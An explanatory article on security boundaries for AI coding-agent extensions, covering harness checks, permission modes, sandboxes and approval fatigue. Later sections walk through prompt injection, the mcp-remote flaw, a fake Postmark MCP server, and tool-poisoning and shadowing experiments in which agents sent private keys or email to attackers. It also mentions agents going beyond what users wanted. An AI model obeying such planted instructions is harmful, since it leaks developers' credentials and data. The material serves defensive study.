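# Security boundaries for extensions to AI coding agents: MCP servers, skills, plugins and hooks

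## How a coding agent takes on outside extensions

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading and editing code, running commands and calling tools for a developer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Developers can extend an agent in four main ways. They can connect it to an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. They can give it a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. They can set up a hook, a command or check that runs automatically when a specified event occurs. Or they can install a plugin, a bundle that may contain any of these.

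Developers often use extensions written by other people, which gives those people some influence over what happens on the developers' machines. How much influence they have depends on where the extension enters the agent's loop and what the surrounding software checks before it acts.

### The agent loop

The software surrounding a coding agent's model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model.

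A language model only produces text. To read a file, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness parses the request, checks it, carries it out and returns the result. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this process through the publicly available source code of Claude Code version 2.1.88. In that design, the model never accesses the disk or the network directly. The paper also cites a community estimate that about 1.6% of the code concerns the model's decisions and the rest is operational infrastructure.

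Each pass through the loop has three steps:

1. The harness assembles what the model will see: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and any text that hooks have added.
2. The model picks an action. It either answers in plain text, which normally ends the turn, or makes a tool call.
3. The harness checks the call against the permission rules (settings that allow a call, deny it or make the harness ask the user), runs any hooks, executes the call and appends the result to the conversation.

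The loop then repeats with a longer conversation. In step one, the model now reads whatever a tool returned in step three alongside the developer's request, which is where much of the security trouble with extensions starts.

### One repair, with extensions added

In Liu and colleagues' running example, a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in auth.test.ts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this kind of job into six steps: the agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again.

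Built-in tools are enough for all of that. Version 2.1.88 had up to 54 of them, of which 19 were always present and the rest depended on settings and the type of user. With these tools alone, the agent can run any command that the developer could run from the terminal.

Suppose a colleague has written a skill that explains how the team repairs its login tests. At first, the harness includes only the skill's name and a short description in the model's input. If the description seems to fit the task, the model calls a built-in tool to load the skill, and the harness adds the full instructions to the conversation. The agent then works from the colleague's instructions as well as the developer's request.

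Perhaps the test fails because a record in the test database lacks a field. An MCP server for that database can offer a query tool, which appears in the same flat list as the built-in tools and which the model calls in the same way. The harness passes the request to the server, which may be a program on the same machine or a remote service, and the server returns the rows as text. Liu and colleagues found that when a server's tool has the same name as a built-in tool, the built-in one takes precedence.

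Next the model edits the source file. The developer has a hook that runs a linter, a program that looks for style problems and simple errors, after every edit. The edit is the event that triggers the hook, so the harness runs the linter without the model deciding to. The harness can send the problems the linter finds back to the model, which then corrects its edit. A hook set to run before the edit could have blocked it.

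If the team had packaged the skill, the server and the hook as a plugin, one installation would have put all three in place. Claude Code's plugin loader sends each part where it would have gone if installed separately, so the plugin adds no new kind of behaviour.

### What the four kinds contain

An MCP server supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The server's author writes all of this, and the model reads it to decide when to call the tool. In version 2.1.88, servers could come from project, user or organisation settings, and plugins could add more while the program was running.

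A skill is a directory with a SKILL.md file, which has a short header followed by instructions. Liu and colleagues counted more than fifteen header fields that Claude Code reads, some of which change how the harness behaves. A developer can use these fields to request access to additional tools, select a different model, or define hooks that take effect once the agent invokes the skill.

Hooks could run at 27 events in the version that Liu and colleagues examined. Five of these are part of the process that authorises tool calls. The others include the start and end of a session, a new message from the user, a change to a watched file, and the moment before the harness condenses a long conversation. A hook can run a shell command, send a request to a web address, put a question to a language model, or start a second agent to verify something.

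A plugin could hold ten types of component: commands, agents, skills, hooks, MCP servers, language servers (which help navigate code), output styles, channels, settings and user configuration. Most plugins reach developers through a marketplace, a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch them. To use a third-party plugin, a developer registers the marketplace and then installs the plugin from it, according to *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a study of Claude Code marketplaces.

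### Context cost, and why there are four mechanisms

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Liu and colleagues give the limit as 200,000 tokens (word fragments) for older Claude models and one million for the Claude 4.6 series. Tool descriptions, instructions and results must fit in that space along with the code. An extension's context cost is the share of the space it takes up, and Liu and colleagues rank the four mechanisms by this cost. The table shows their ranking alongside the one in *Extend Claude Code*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, as it stood in November 2026.

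| Extension | What it adds | Where it enters the loop | Cost in Liu and colleagues, April 2026 | Cost in Anthropic, November 2026 |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Hook | An automatic action at an event | Mainly before and after a tool call | Zero by default | Zero unless it returns text |
| Skill | Instructions | Assembly of the model's input | Low | Low |
| Plugin | Any mixture of parts | All three steps | Medium, but varies | Not ranked |
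| MCP server | Tools and data from outside | The list of tools the model can call | High | Low until the model uses a tool |

Published token counts give a sense of scale for the April column. In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 50 to 280 tokens for the description of each installed skill. They contrast this with the official MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub, where about 93 tool definitions took up tens of thousands of tokens before any work began. Most of these researchers work at SylphAI, which makes a coding agent and promotes an alternative to installing skills, so they have a reason to emphasize how many tokens installed extensions use. Even allowing for that, the gap between a one-line description and a long set of schemas is large.

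Liu and colleagues explain the four mechanisms by how much of the model's input each one takes up. Some frameworks offer only one mechanism, in which every customisation is usually a callable tool. A linting rule would then need a tool definition that stays in the model's input, although the model has nothing to decide about it. With separate mechanisms, a developer can add many extensions that take up little input and add new tools only for jobs that need them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers then have more to learn before they can pick the right mechanism.

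This explanation is reconstructed from the code, not taken from its designers. Anthropic's documentation points to another difference. A hook fires on its event without any decision by the model, while a skill is text that the model interprets, so the outcome can vary. This difference would remain even if extensions used no context, because a tool that the model may choose not to call cannot guarantee that a check runs every time. It is probably the better of the two reasons, and it has held up better over time.

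The amount of context an extension uses is also a poor guide to its risk. Hooks are among the extensions that use the least context, yet a hook can run a program on the developer's machine without a request from the model. If the hook returns no text, the model's context may contain no sign that it ran.

### What has changed since April

Liu and colleagues described one version of a product that changes quickly. By November, Anthropic's documentation referred to version 2.1.283, and parts of the April description are no longer accurate.

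The largest change is in how Claude Code loads MCP servers. At the start of a session, it now loads only the names of their tools and any general instructions from the server. It fetches a tool's full schema when a task calls for it. Liu and colleagues had already noted that loading was deferred when a tool-search feature was on; the documentation now gives this as the default. In Anthropic's example session for explaining context, MCP tool names take 120 tokens and skill descriptions take 450, which reverses the April order for those two. The figures depend entirely on how many of each a developer has installed. The model still receives a server's own description of a tool, but later and less often.

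The event table in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* has 33 entries, six more than in April. The additions include events before and after a model switch, and a hook on the earlier event can block the switch.

Plugins can now also contain hooks written as JavaScript functions, which Claude Code calls inside its own process. Anthropic calls such a plugin a "mod". An ordinary command hook is a separate program that receives a message and sends back an answer, whereas a mod's code runs within the harness, the software that checks and carries out the model's requests. There is therefore less separation between harness and extension than the April analysis would suggest.

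The documentation no longer gives a single figure for how much a plugin adds to a session, which makes sense because plugins vary so much. Anthropic warns that an enabled plugin is part of every session, even those in which the developer never uses it. The names and descriptions of its skills stay in the model's input, its MCP servers keep running, and its hooks run when their events occur.

### The same parts in other products

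Claude Code is the best-documented case, but the same pattern appears across the industry. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven systems, mostly in their July 2026 releases, and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP. In the April edition of their study, six of the eight systems supported skills and six supported MCP.

Pi, an open-source agent with a deliberately small core, broke the tie between skills and MCP by supporting only skills. Its documentation rejects MCP and recommends command-line tools with readme files instead. Only two systems, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, supported neither. Mini-SWE-Agent is a research baseline of about 100 lines, and its developers report scores on a standard bug-fixing test in the same range as those of far larger systems. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but an agent evidently does not need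 extensions to fix bugs, and developers add them for convenience and to give the agent access to more tools and data.

One of the eleven, OpenClaw, is a messaging assistant that delegates coding to other agents. Without it, the counts are eight of ten for skills and seven of ten for MCP, so the proportions change little.

Vendors have also begun to copy one another's formats. Codex's hook events have nearly the same names as Claude Code's. Among open-source agents, OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format, and OpenCode searches the folders where Claude Code keeps its skills, so a skill that a developer installed for Claude Code also works in OpenCode without modification. A decision to trust a skill in one product can therefore carry over to another with different checks.

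The vocabulary has not converged to the same degree. Yin and colleagues compared three products and found that "plugin" names a different object in each:

- In Claude Code a plugin contains skills, along with hooks, MCP servers and other parts.
- In the Codex application plugins and skills appear side by side in parallel lists, although a plugin there may also contain skills.
- In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, skills and plugins are two of seven categories at the same level.

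"Skill" was the only term that meant the same thing everywhere. Across 75 agents, Yin and colleagues still counted 54 different places in a project where a skill might be stored, so a developer who wants to know which extensions are active has to learn how each product arranges them.

Figures for how widely people use extensions are weaker than figures for which products support them. In a July 2026 crawl, Yin and colleagues found 56,804 public skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories. They treat this count as an upper bound because it includes mirrors and duplicate copies. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of MCP servers and the projects that use them, contains 9,200 server declarations from project files. These figures measure how much people have published and configured, but not how many developers run the extensions or how often.

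### Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Two kinds of attack matter most for extensions, and both follow from the way the loop works.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model takes as an instruction. In the repair job, the agent might open the readme of an outside code library to understand an error. Someone has planted a sentence there telling AI assistants to include the project's access keys in their next bug report. That sentence is now in the model's input along with the developer's request, and the model may act on it. Some harnesses label untrusted text. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands, for instance, wraps text from the repository in such labels. The labels are also text that the model has to interpret, so they help only to the extent that the model follows them.

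A supply-chain attack arrives through software or content that the victim chose to install. For example, a developer installs a plugin that tidies up code, and it works well for months. Then an attacker takes over the plugin author's account and publishes an update with an added hook that sends the developer's passwords elsewhere. This attack does not need to mislead the model, because the harness runs installed hooks itself.

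A developer chooses to install a skill, but the skill is also text that the model will follow. Yin and colleagues observe that a skill fetched from elsewhere uses the same channel as prompt injection. Anthropic's guidance on adding plugins separates the parts that are instructions, such as skills and commands, from the parts that can run code, such as hooks, agents and "local connectors". Local connectors run a program on the user's own machine or one in the cloud, while other connectors reach a service over the internet. The distinction is useful when reviewing a plugin, but a skill with no code can still include an instruction to run a command, which the agent can carry out in its terminal.

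## How much trust each kind of extension receives

"Trust budget" is shorthand for the authority an extension receives compared with the checks it must pass first. It is not an established measure. Liu and colleagues rank extensions by how much context they use, and Anthropic's documentation sorts permission modes by how much the agent can do without asking, but neither gives an MCP server or a hook an overall score. The shorthand is useful because extensions with more authority do not always face more checks. A remote server that offers one read-only tool has little authority, yet it may need the developer's approval for every call. A hook that arrives inside a plugin may be able to run any program on the machine after a single approval.

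### Four questions about one extension

In the login-test repair, the agent queries a test database through an MCP server. A developer could ask four different things about that server:

- How much of the model's input do its tool names and descriptions take up? This is its context cost.
- Will the harness let a particular query go ahead? This is permission to act, which the harness settles call by call.
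- What can the server's program reach on the machine while it runs? This is isolation, which the operating system enforces if someone has set it up.
- What did the developer agree to, and when? This is consent.

Liu and colleagues describe permission and isolation in Claude Code as separate axes, so an approved command can still run inside a sandbox that blocks access to most of the disk. Conversely, the harness may ask for approval of every query to a local MCP server, yet once the server's program is running, it can read files that no query mentions. A developer can also click "approve" without understanding the request, so a record of consent is little evidence of how well anyone checked it.

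### What each kind receives

The table applies these questions to the four kinds of extension in Claude Code.

| | MCP server | Skill | Plugin | Hook |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Who writes it | The server's author | Anyone who can write instructions | The plugin's author | The developer, an administrator, or the author of a plugin or skill |
| What triggers it | The model calls one of its tools | The model judges it relevant to the task | Whatever triggers each part | An event, with no decision by the model |
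| Where it runs | On the user's machine or a remote one | In the model's input; its scripts run through the shell | Wherever each part runs; a mod runs inside the harness | Usually as a separate program on the user's machine |
| Whose privileges it has | The user's if local, its operator's if remote | The agent's, and so usually the user's | Those of its parts; a mod has the harness's own | The user's, for a command hook |
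| What the harness checks | Each tool call, but not the server's internal work | The tool calls it leads to | The manifest's format, then each part as usual | The format of some replies, but not what the program does |
| When the user consents | On adding the server, and perhaps at each call | At installation, and perhaps at later tool calls | At installation, for all parts together | When someone configures it or installs its plugin |

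An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it, so a local MCP server or command hook can usually read whatever the developer can read, unless it runs in a sandbox.

Hooks also have some authority over the checks. A pre-tool hook can block a call or change its inputs, and a post-tool hook can rewrite an MCP tool's output before it reaches the model. According to Anthropic, a post-tool hook can also attach a note for the classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions in some sessions. The classifier does not normally receive tool results, because hostile text in them might influence its decisions. A hook's author can therefore send text to the classifier in a way that a web page's author cannot.

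For MCP servers and skills there is a published comparison. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, set them beside ChatGPT Plugins, an OpenAI mechanism that closed in April 2024. Those plugins were not bundles like Claude Code's. Each one was a remote service with a typed list of permitted operations, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. The comparison covers nine dimensions, of which four depend on the specification:

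- the format in which instructions reach the model
- the separation between instructions and data
- whether an extension must declare what it will use
- how broad and lasting the user's approval is

The researchers graded ChatGPT Plugins as protected on all four, and skills as exposed or critically exposed on all four. MCP fell in between. Its typed operations preserve part of the separation between instructions and data, and a client can ask the user to confirm each action. The grades are the researchers' judgements, not measured attack rates, and the comparison leaves out hooks and bundled plugins.

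Other properties depend on the product that runs the extension. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation. A description of how much trust skills receive is therefore incomplete without the name of the product.

The skill format has an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use, but the specification does not require harnesses to enforce it. Claude Code uses the field when it authorises tool calls, while the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building other agents, ignores it. Liu and colleagues describe the field in Claude Code as giving the skill access to additional tools, so it may expand the skill's access rather than limit it.

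Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a skill can then do. The user sees a description and perhaps the current instructions, but the approval lasts across sessions, covers every action the skill may direct, and remains valid after the skill's content changes. Claude Code is stricter about permissions granted for a single session. Liu and colleagues found that it discards them when the user resumes an old session, so that old decisions do not carry over into changed circumstances.

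### Low context cost does not mean low risk

The ranking by context use does not match a ranking by risk, since hooks use no context by default but can run programs without input from the model.

Skills have a milder form of the problem. They use few tokens partly because a script's source code stays out of the model's input. Li and colleagues explain that the agent runs the script and receives only its output. A script that copies files elsewhere and then prints a harmless result uses the same number of tokens as a harmless script with the same output.

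The amount of context an extension uses does not track its authority. When Claude Code began to load tool schemas only on demand, connected MCP servers used much less context, but their programs kept the same privileges and their tools could do the same things as before.

Extensions that use more context aren't necessarily safer either. A long schema gives a reviewer something to read, but a server's author can describe a tool accurately and still write dangerous code behind it. A hook that only checks a file's style uses little context and is harmless if its code does what its author says.

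### Permission modes

A permission mode sets how much the agent can do before the harness stops to ask. Liu and colleagues counted seven modes in the April source code, including one internal mode that passes a sub-agent's request up to the main session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the other six:

| Mode | What can happen without a prompt |
| - | - |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves; edits wait for an approved plan |
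| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files in the working directory, and common file commands |
| Auto | Most actions, with the classifier reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Actions that need no approval or already have it; the harness denies the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

These modes do not form a simple scale from safe to unsafe. "Don't ask" can be one of the strictest settings even though it never interrupts the user, because the harness denies any action that would have needed a prompt. It suits automated jobs with a short list of permitted actions. Plan mode can be weaker than it sounds. In a terminal session that the user started with bypass mode available, Claude Code tells the model not to edit but does not block the edit if the model tries.

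Claude Code now prompts users less by default. It used to start in Manual mode, but since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. File reads and most edits inside the project go ahead directly, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to the classifier for review. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because it would let commands skip that review.

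If a repository's settings file requests auto or bypass mode, the loosest modes, Claude Code ignores the request. An ordinary allow rule also cannot pre-approve writes to Claude Code's own configuration files or to folders such as .git. Without that protection, an agent with permission to edit files could give itself a new hook or MCP server.

### The rule that a denial wins

Users and administrators can add permission rules on top of any mode. Anthropic gives the order of evaluation as deny, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides. A deny rule therefore overrides even a more specific allow rule. In Liu and colleagues' example, a developer who denies all shell commands cannot make an exception for the test command. This order is less flexible, but an administrator can tell whether something is off limits by reading only the deny rules.

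The harness enforces these rules, so the model cannot override them. A rule that denies a whole MCP server removes the server's tools from the list given to the model. A pre-tool hook that returns "allow" does not override a deny rule, and according to Anthropic, a deny rule still blocks its tool in bypass mode.

The documentation now states that an installed mod, which runs inside the harness, can approve some calls that a deny rule would block, so an extension can override a rule meant to contain it. A plugin that only adds a skill cannot do this, so it is worth checking what a plugin contains before deciding how much to trust it.

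Shell commands pose a different problem, because rules match text and there are many ways to write the same command. Even a deny rule, which always takes precedence when the harness applies it, can fail if the harness skips the check. Liu and colleagues also cite security researchers who found that Claude Code stopped checking each part of a very long compound command against the deny rules and showed one general prompt instead, because the detailed checks had been freezing the interface.

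### What approval is worth as a safeguard

Many of these checks end with a person reading a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. To find out what happens when a command is harmful, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

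The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only six that a person caught, so requiring both reviews would have raised the total blocked to 943.

The gap seems too large to be explained only by Anthropic's interest in defending a product decision, or by testers taking less care than they might have with their own code. The decline over a session also fits the usual explanation, approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

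In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The sample is small, and the classifier has changed since. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

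A permission prompt covers only the model's tool calls, which is a further problem for extensions. If a skill leads the agent to run a command, the user has at least a chance to refuse. But a hook runs the same command without a tool call from the model, so even an attentive user gets no request to review, and neither does the classifier.

Many developers have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do say no when they are asked less often and can judge what they are approving. Installation prompts are also infrequent, but a plugin's description is much harder to judge than a plan for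 one's own code.

Isolation reduces the number of permission prompts instead of relying on users to judge each one better. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands and reported that it cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Commands can run without a prompt within set limits on files and network connections, and Claude Code notifies the user when a command tries to exceed them. Both limits are necessary because a compromised agent could send out the developer's keys if network access were unrestricted, or tamper with files to escape the sandbox if file access were unrestricted.

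The 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. The sandbox's value for security depends on whether its limits hold and whether people read the remaining prompts more closely. Anthropic did not report whether people do. Still, the two figures together support dividing decisions between software and people. If people approve nearly everything, a design should reserve their attention for the few decisions that software cannot settle.

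### Three places to put the boundary

Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Claude Code, Codex and the messaging assistant OpenClaw rely on each to different degrees.

Claude Code's security focuses on individual actions. According to Liu and colleagues, it assumes an untrusted model on a trusted developer's machine, so its main boundary lies between the model and everything the model might touch. This design can distinguish a harmless command from a destructive one in the same folder, which a sandbox often cannot do. It suits extensions less well because the code of a hook or a local server is already on the trusted side of that boundary, even though a stranger may have written it. Claude Code also offers an operating-system sandbox, but users have to turn it on.

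Codex relies more on the operating system. Barbaste and colleagues call its sandbox the most serious investment of this kind among the eleven systems they studied. The sandbox restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach, using a different mechanism on each of Linux, macOS and Windows. Some folders, including those that hold Codex's configuration, stay read-only even inside an area where the agent can write. A confused or manipulated agent therefore cannot easily change its own rules, whatever a user has approved. However, a sandbox around the agent's commands does not contain an MCP server that started outside it, and no local sandbox can limit what a remote server does with the data it receives.

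Codex also checks individual actions before the sandbox takes effect. It applies written policy rules, runs hooks, and can send a doubtful command to a reviewing model called Guardian. If Guardian times out or returns an unreadable answer, Codex refuses the command. Barbaste and colleagues wrote in April that Codex, unlike Claude Code, lacked a model-based reviewer. They withdrew that contrast in July, and the two products now differ mainly in emphasis.

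OpenClaw puts its security boundary at the gateway, the long-running program that connects messaging services to its agents. It assumes one trusted operator and focuses on who may connect. It requires new contacts to go through pairing, accepts only listed senders, and gives each connection a role with limited permissions. This suits an assistant that strangers can message. After the gateway accepts a request, OpenClaw relies on lists of allowed tools and on approval for some actions. It does not have Claude Code's general review of each call.

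The gateway design also changes how far an extension reaches. A Claude Code plugin affects the sessions of the developer who enabled it, whereas an OpenClaw plugin adds capabilities to the gateway that all of its agents share. Liu and colleagues report that OpenClaw's security documentation rules out using one gateway to separate users who are hostile to each other. They describe an optional sandbox for OpenClaw with several backends, while Barbaste and colleagues list none. By either account, an extension in a default installation runs without a sandbox.

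OpenCode can load skills from Claude Code's folders. It has no operating-system isolation and by default allows most actions inside the project without asking, so these skills could run in OpenCode without Claude Code's classifier or a permission prompt.

### Trust according to source

Permission rules mostly depend on which tool the model calls, regardless of who wrote the text that led to the call. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also takes into account where a skill came from. Barbaste and colleagues report that it sorts skills into built-in, trusted and community tiers, scans them for signs of prompt injection when a user installs them, and can quarantine them.

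The tiers are the closest mechanism in these products to an explicit trust budget, because they base a skill's treatment on its origin. They also match how developers tend to think about software from a known publisher. Their weakness is that a publisher's reputation is not evidence about a particular version. An attacker who took over a trusted publisher's account would initially receive the same trust as the publisher.

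Hermes has other protections besides the tiers. It refuses a short list of destructive commands even when the user has turned off approvals, and it fixes the approval setting at start-up so that a malicious skill cannot change it during a session. Hermes has no operating-system sandbox of its own, but it can run commands in a container or on another machine. It skips its checks for dangerous commands inside a container unless the container has access to a folder on the user's own machine.

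## MCP servers and the text they send to the model

An MCP server can affect a coding agent by doing work on request, such as querying a database, and by supplying text to the model. The model receives the names and descriptions of the server's tools before a call and the results afterwards. Permission prompts mostly concern the calls, but much of the security research on MCP concerns the text, which can reach the model without the user seeing it.

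### From tool list to result

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. In its vocabulary the harness is the "host", and it talks to servers through connectors called clients. In the login-test repair, the agent queries a test database through a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tools, sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
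2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description and an input schema. The definition may also include a display title, a schema for the output, and annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as whether the tool only reads data.
3. The harness offers the tools to the model, in Claude Code by name first.
4. The model picks the query tool and writes the arguments, in this case a database query.
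5. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, once the harness has allowed the call.
6. The server runs the query and returns the result as text, images, audio, links or structured data. The harness adds it to the conversation.

A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a username or a confirmation. The client then collects the input from the user and resends the call with it.

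Earlier versions of the protocol began with a handshake and kept a session open. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions first among the major changes. A server's tool list is no longer allowed to vary between connections, but it may still change over time and depend on the credentials sent with the request. A reviewer who inspects a server with one account may therefore not see the tools that a colleague's agent receives later or with another account. Products also need time to adopt the new version, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out on release day.

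### What the user sees

How much of a tool's text the user sees depends on the client.

| Text | Who writes it | What the user normally sees |
| - | - | - |
| Tool name and title | The server's author | Usually a name |
| Description | The server's author | Often a simplified version, or nothing |
| Input schema | The server's author | Whatever the client chooses to show |
| Annotations | The server's author | Nothing in approval prompts, as of March 2026 |
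| Arguments of a call | The model | The full text or a summary |
| Result | The server's program, often with text from other people | The full text or a summary |

The specification marks binding rules with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, and they SHOULD show a call's inputs to the user before sending them. The tools page has no similar recommendation to show the user the full text of a tool's description.

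### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's own machine. The client usually starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The server normally runs with the same privileges as the client. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, clients SHOULD run local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, but the protocol does not require it. A server's messages to the client need not reveal which other files it has read.

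A remote server runs on its operator's computers and communicates over the internet. It cannot read the developer's disk directly and receives only what the client sends, though its replies may lead the agent to send more. The operator can keep that data. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator can also change the server's code or descriptions without any action by the user. A developer can pin a local server to a reviewed version, but cannot do the same with a remote one.

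A local server therefore puts more of the machine at risk, while a remote one is harder to review and keep unchanged. If a server handles customer records, where the data goes may matter more than what the server can do to a laptop.

### Four sources of risk

Four different problems can make an MCP server dangerous:

- **A flawed server** has an honest author but contains a mistake that someone else can exploit.
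- **A malicious server** contains code or text that its author wrote to harm the user.
- **An honest server that relays hostile content** works correctly, but the data it returns includes instructions from an attacker.
- **A server whose description changes after approval** may have been harmless when the user reviewed it.

Flaws in a server, malicious servers and misleading text from third parties call for different responses. An update can fix a flaw in a calendar server, but it won't stop strangers from writing misleading invitations. Careful review before installation may catch a malicious server, but not text that its author adds later.

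Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group's threat model, divides the problem more finely, into twelve categories and almost forty threats. It separates familiar security problems that AI makes worse from new ones. It appeared in March, before the July revision of the protocol removed sessions, so it does not cover that change.

A trustworthy server can still pass hostile text to the model. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) cite a demonstration in which an attacker wrote instructions into the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server passed the text to the agent, and a separate tool for running code let the agent act on it. In the repair job, the same thing could happen if a stranger typed instructions into a sign-up form and the text ended up in the test database.

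The maintainers explain the danger using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who controls some of that content. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers assess risk for the whole session. For example, an otherwise harmless email search tool may be dangerous in a session where the agent can also post to the web.

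### A flaw in mcp-remote

mcp-remote is a small program that lets applications built for local servers connect to remote ones. In July 2025 the software company JFrog (2025) announced that a hostile server could exploit a flaw in it to run operating-system commands on the user's machine and take complete control.

MITRE's public record of the flaw, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), traces it to a web address that the remote server supplies for signing in. mcp-remote handled this address unsafely, so a server could use it to run a command. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of publication.

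This attack did not involve the model. The damage could occur while the client was connecting, before the agent made any tool call, so a prompt about tool calls could not have prevented it. The protocol's security guidance now addresses this kind of mistake by requiring clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for signing in and forbidding them to open those addresses through a command shell.

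The Model Context Protocol guidance also describes a flaw in servers that connect many clients to one outside service under a shared identity. Once a user has agreed to the connection, the outside service may recognise the shared identity and skip its consent page for the next request, even if it comes from an attacker's client. The guidance requires these servers to obtain consent for each client separately.

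### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Postmark, an email delivery service, said in a statement that it was not involved and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the package's author copied the code from Postmark's genuine repository. Fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

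The tool's responses to the model looked like those of a working email tool. The server added the extra recipient after it received the model's call, so a user who checked every message before approving it could have seen only the recipients the model had chosen. Reviewing the tool's description would not have helped either, because according to Koi the added recipient was the only change in that version. A developer who had stayed on an earlier version would have avoided the attack.

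The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% of the copies were in use. From this it estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. Koi calls these figures guesswork.

Koi also describes a tool that developers had come to trust over months. That is hard to reconcile with the dates in a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions covered about two days, and the long version history was almost no evidence that the package was reliable.

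The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept working and forwarding their users' email.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The fake Postmark server did its harm through code. A server's text can also do harm, because the model may follow instructions in a tool's description as readily as the developer's request. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, demonstrated this attack and named it "tool poisoning".

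The first experiment used the agent in the code editor Cursor, connected to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description instructed the model to collect confidential files before using the tool. When the user asked for a simple sum, the agent read a private key and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other servers, then sent both to the malicious server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded approval prompt did not show the complete input.

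The second experiment added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The number tool's description now included a false claim that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". It works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because the model has that tool's description in its input while it decides how to use the trusted one.

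These experiments covered one product and gave no success rates, and Invariant Labs was promoting its own security tools for agents. They still show how the attack works and that a harmful server can affect calls to a harmless one. In the second experiment, a user who checked only which tool the agent was about to call would have seen nothing wrong.

### Testing how often poisoning works

*MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions that uses real MCP servers. Earlier benchmarks mostly ran in simulated environments and placed the hostile instructions in a tool's output, which the model reads only after calling the tool. A poisoned description can influence the model earlier, while it is still choosing what to do.

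MCPTox took attack texts written for tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions, where their success rate dropped sharply. A model that resists those texts may still follow instructions written to look like part of a tool's normal documentation. Good test results against one type of attack therefore do not establish that an agent is safe from the other.

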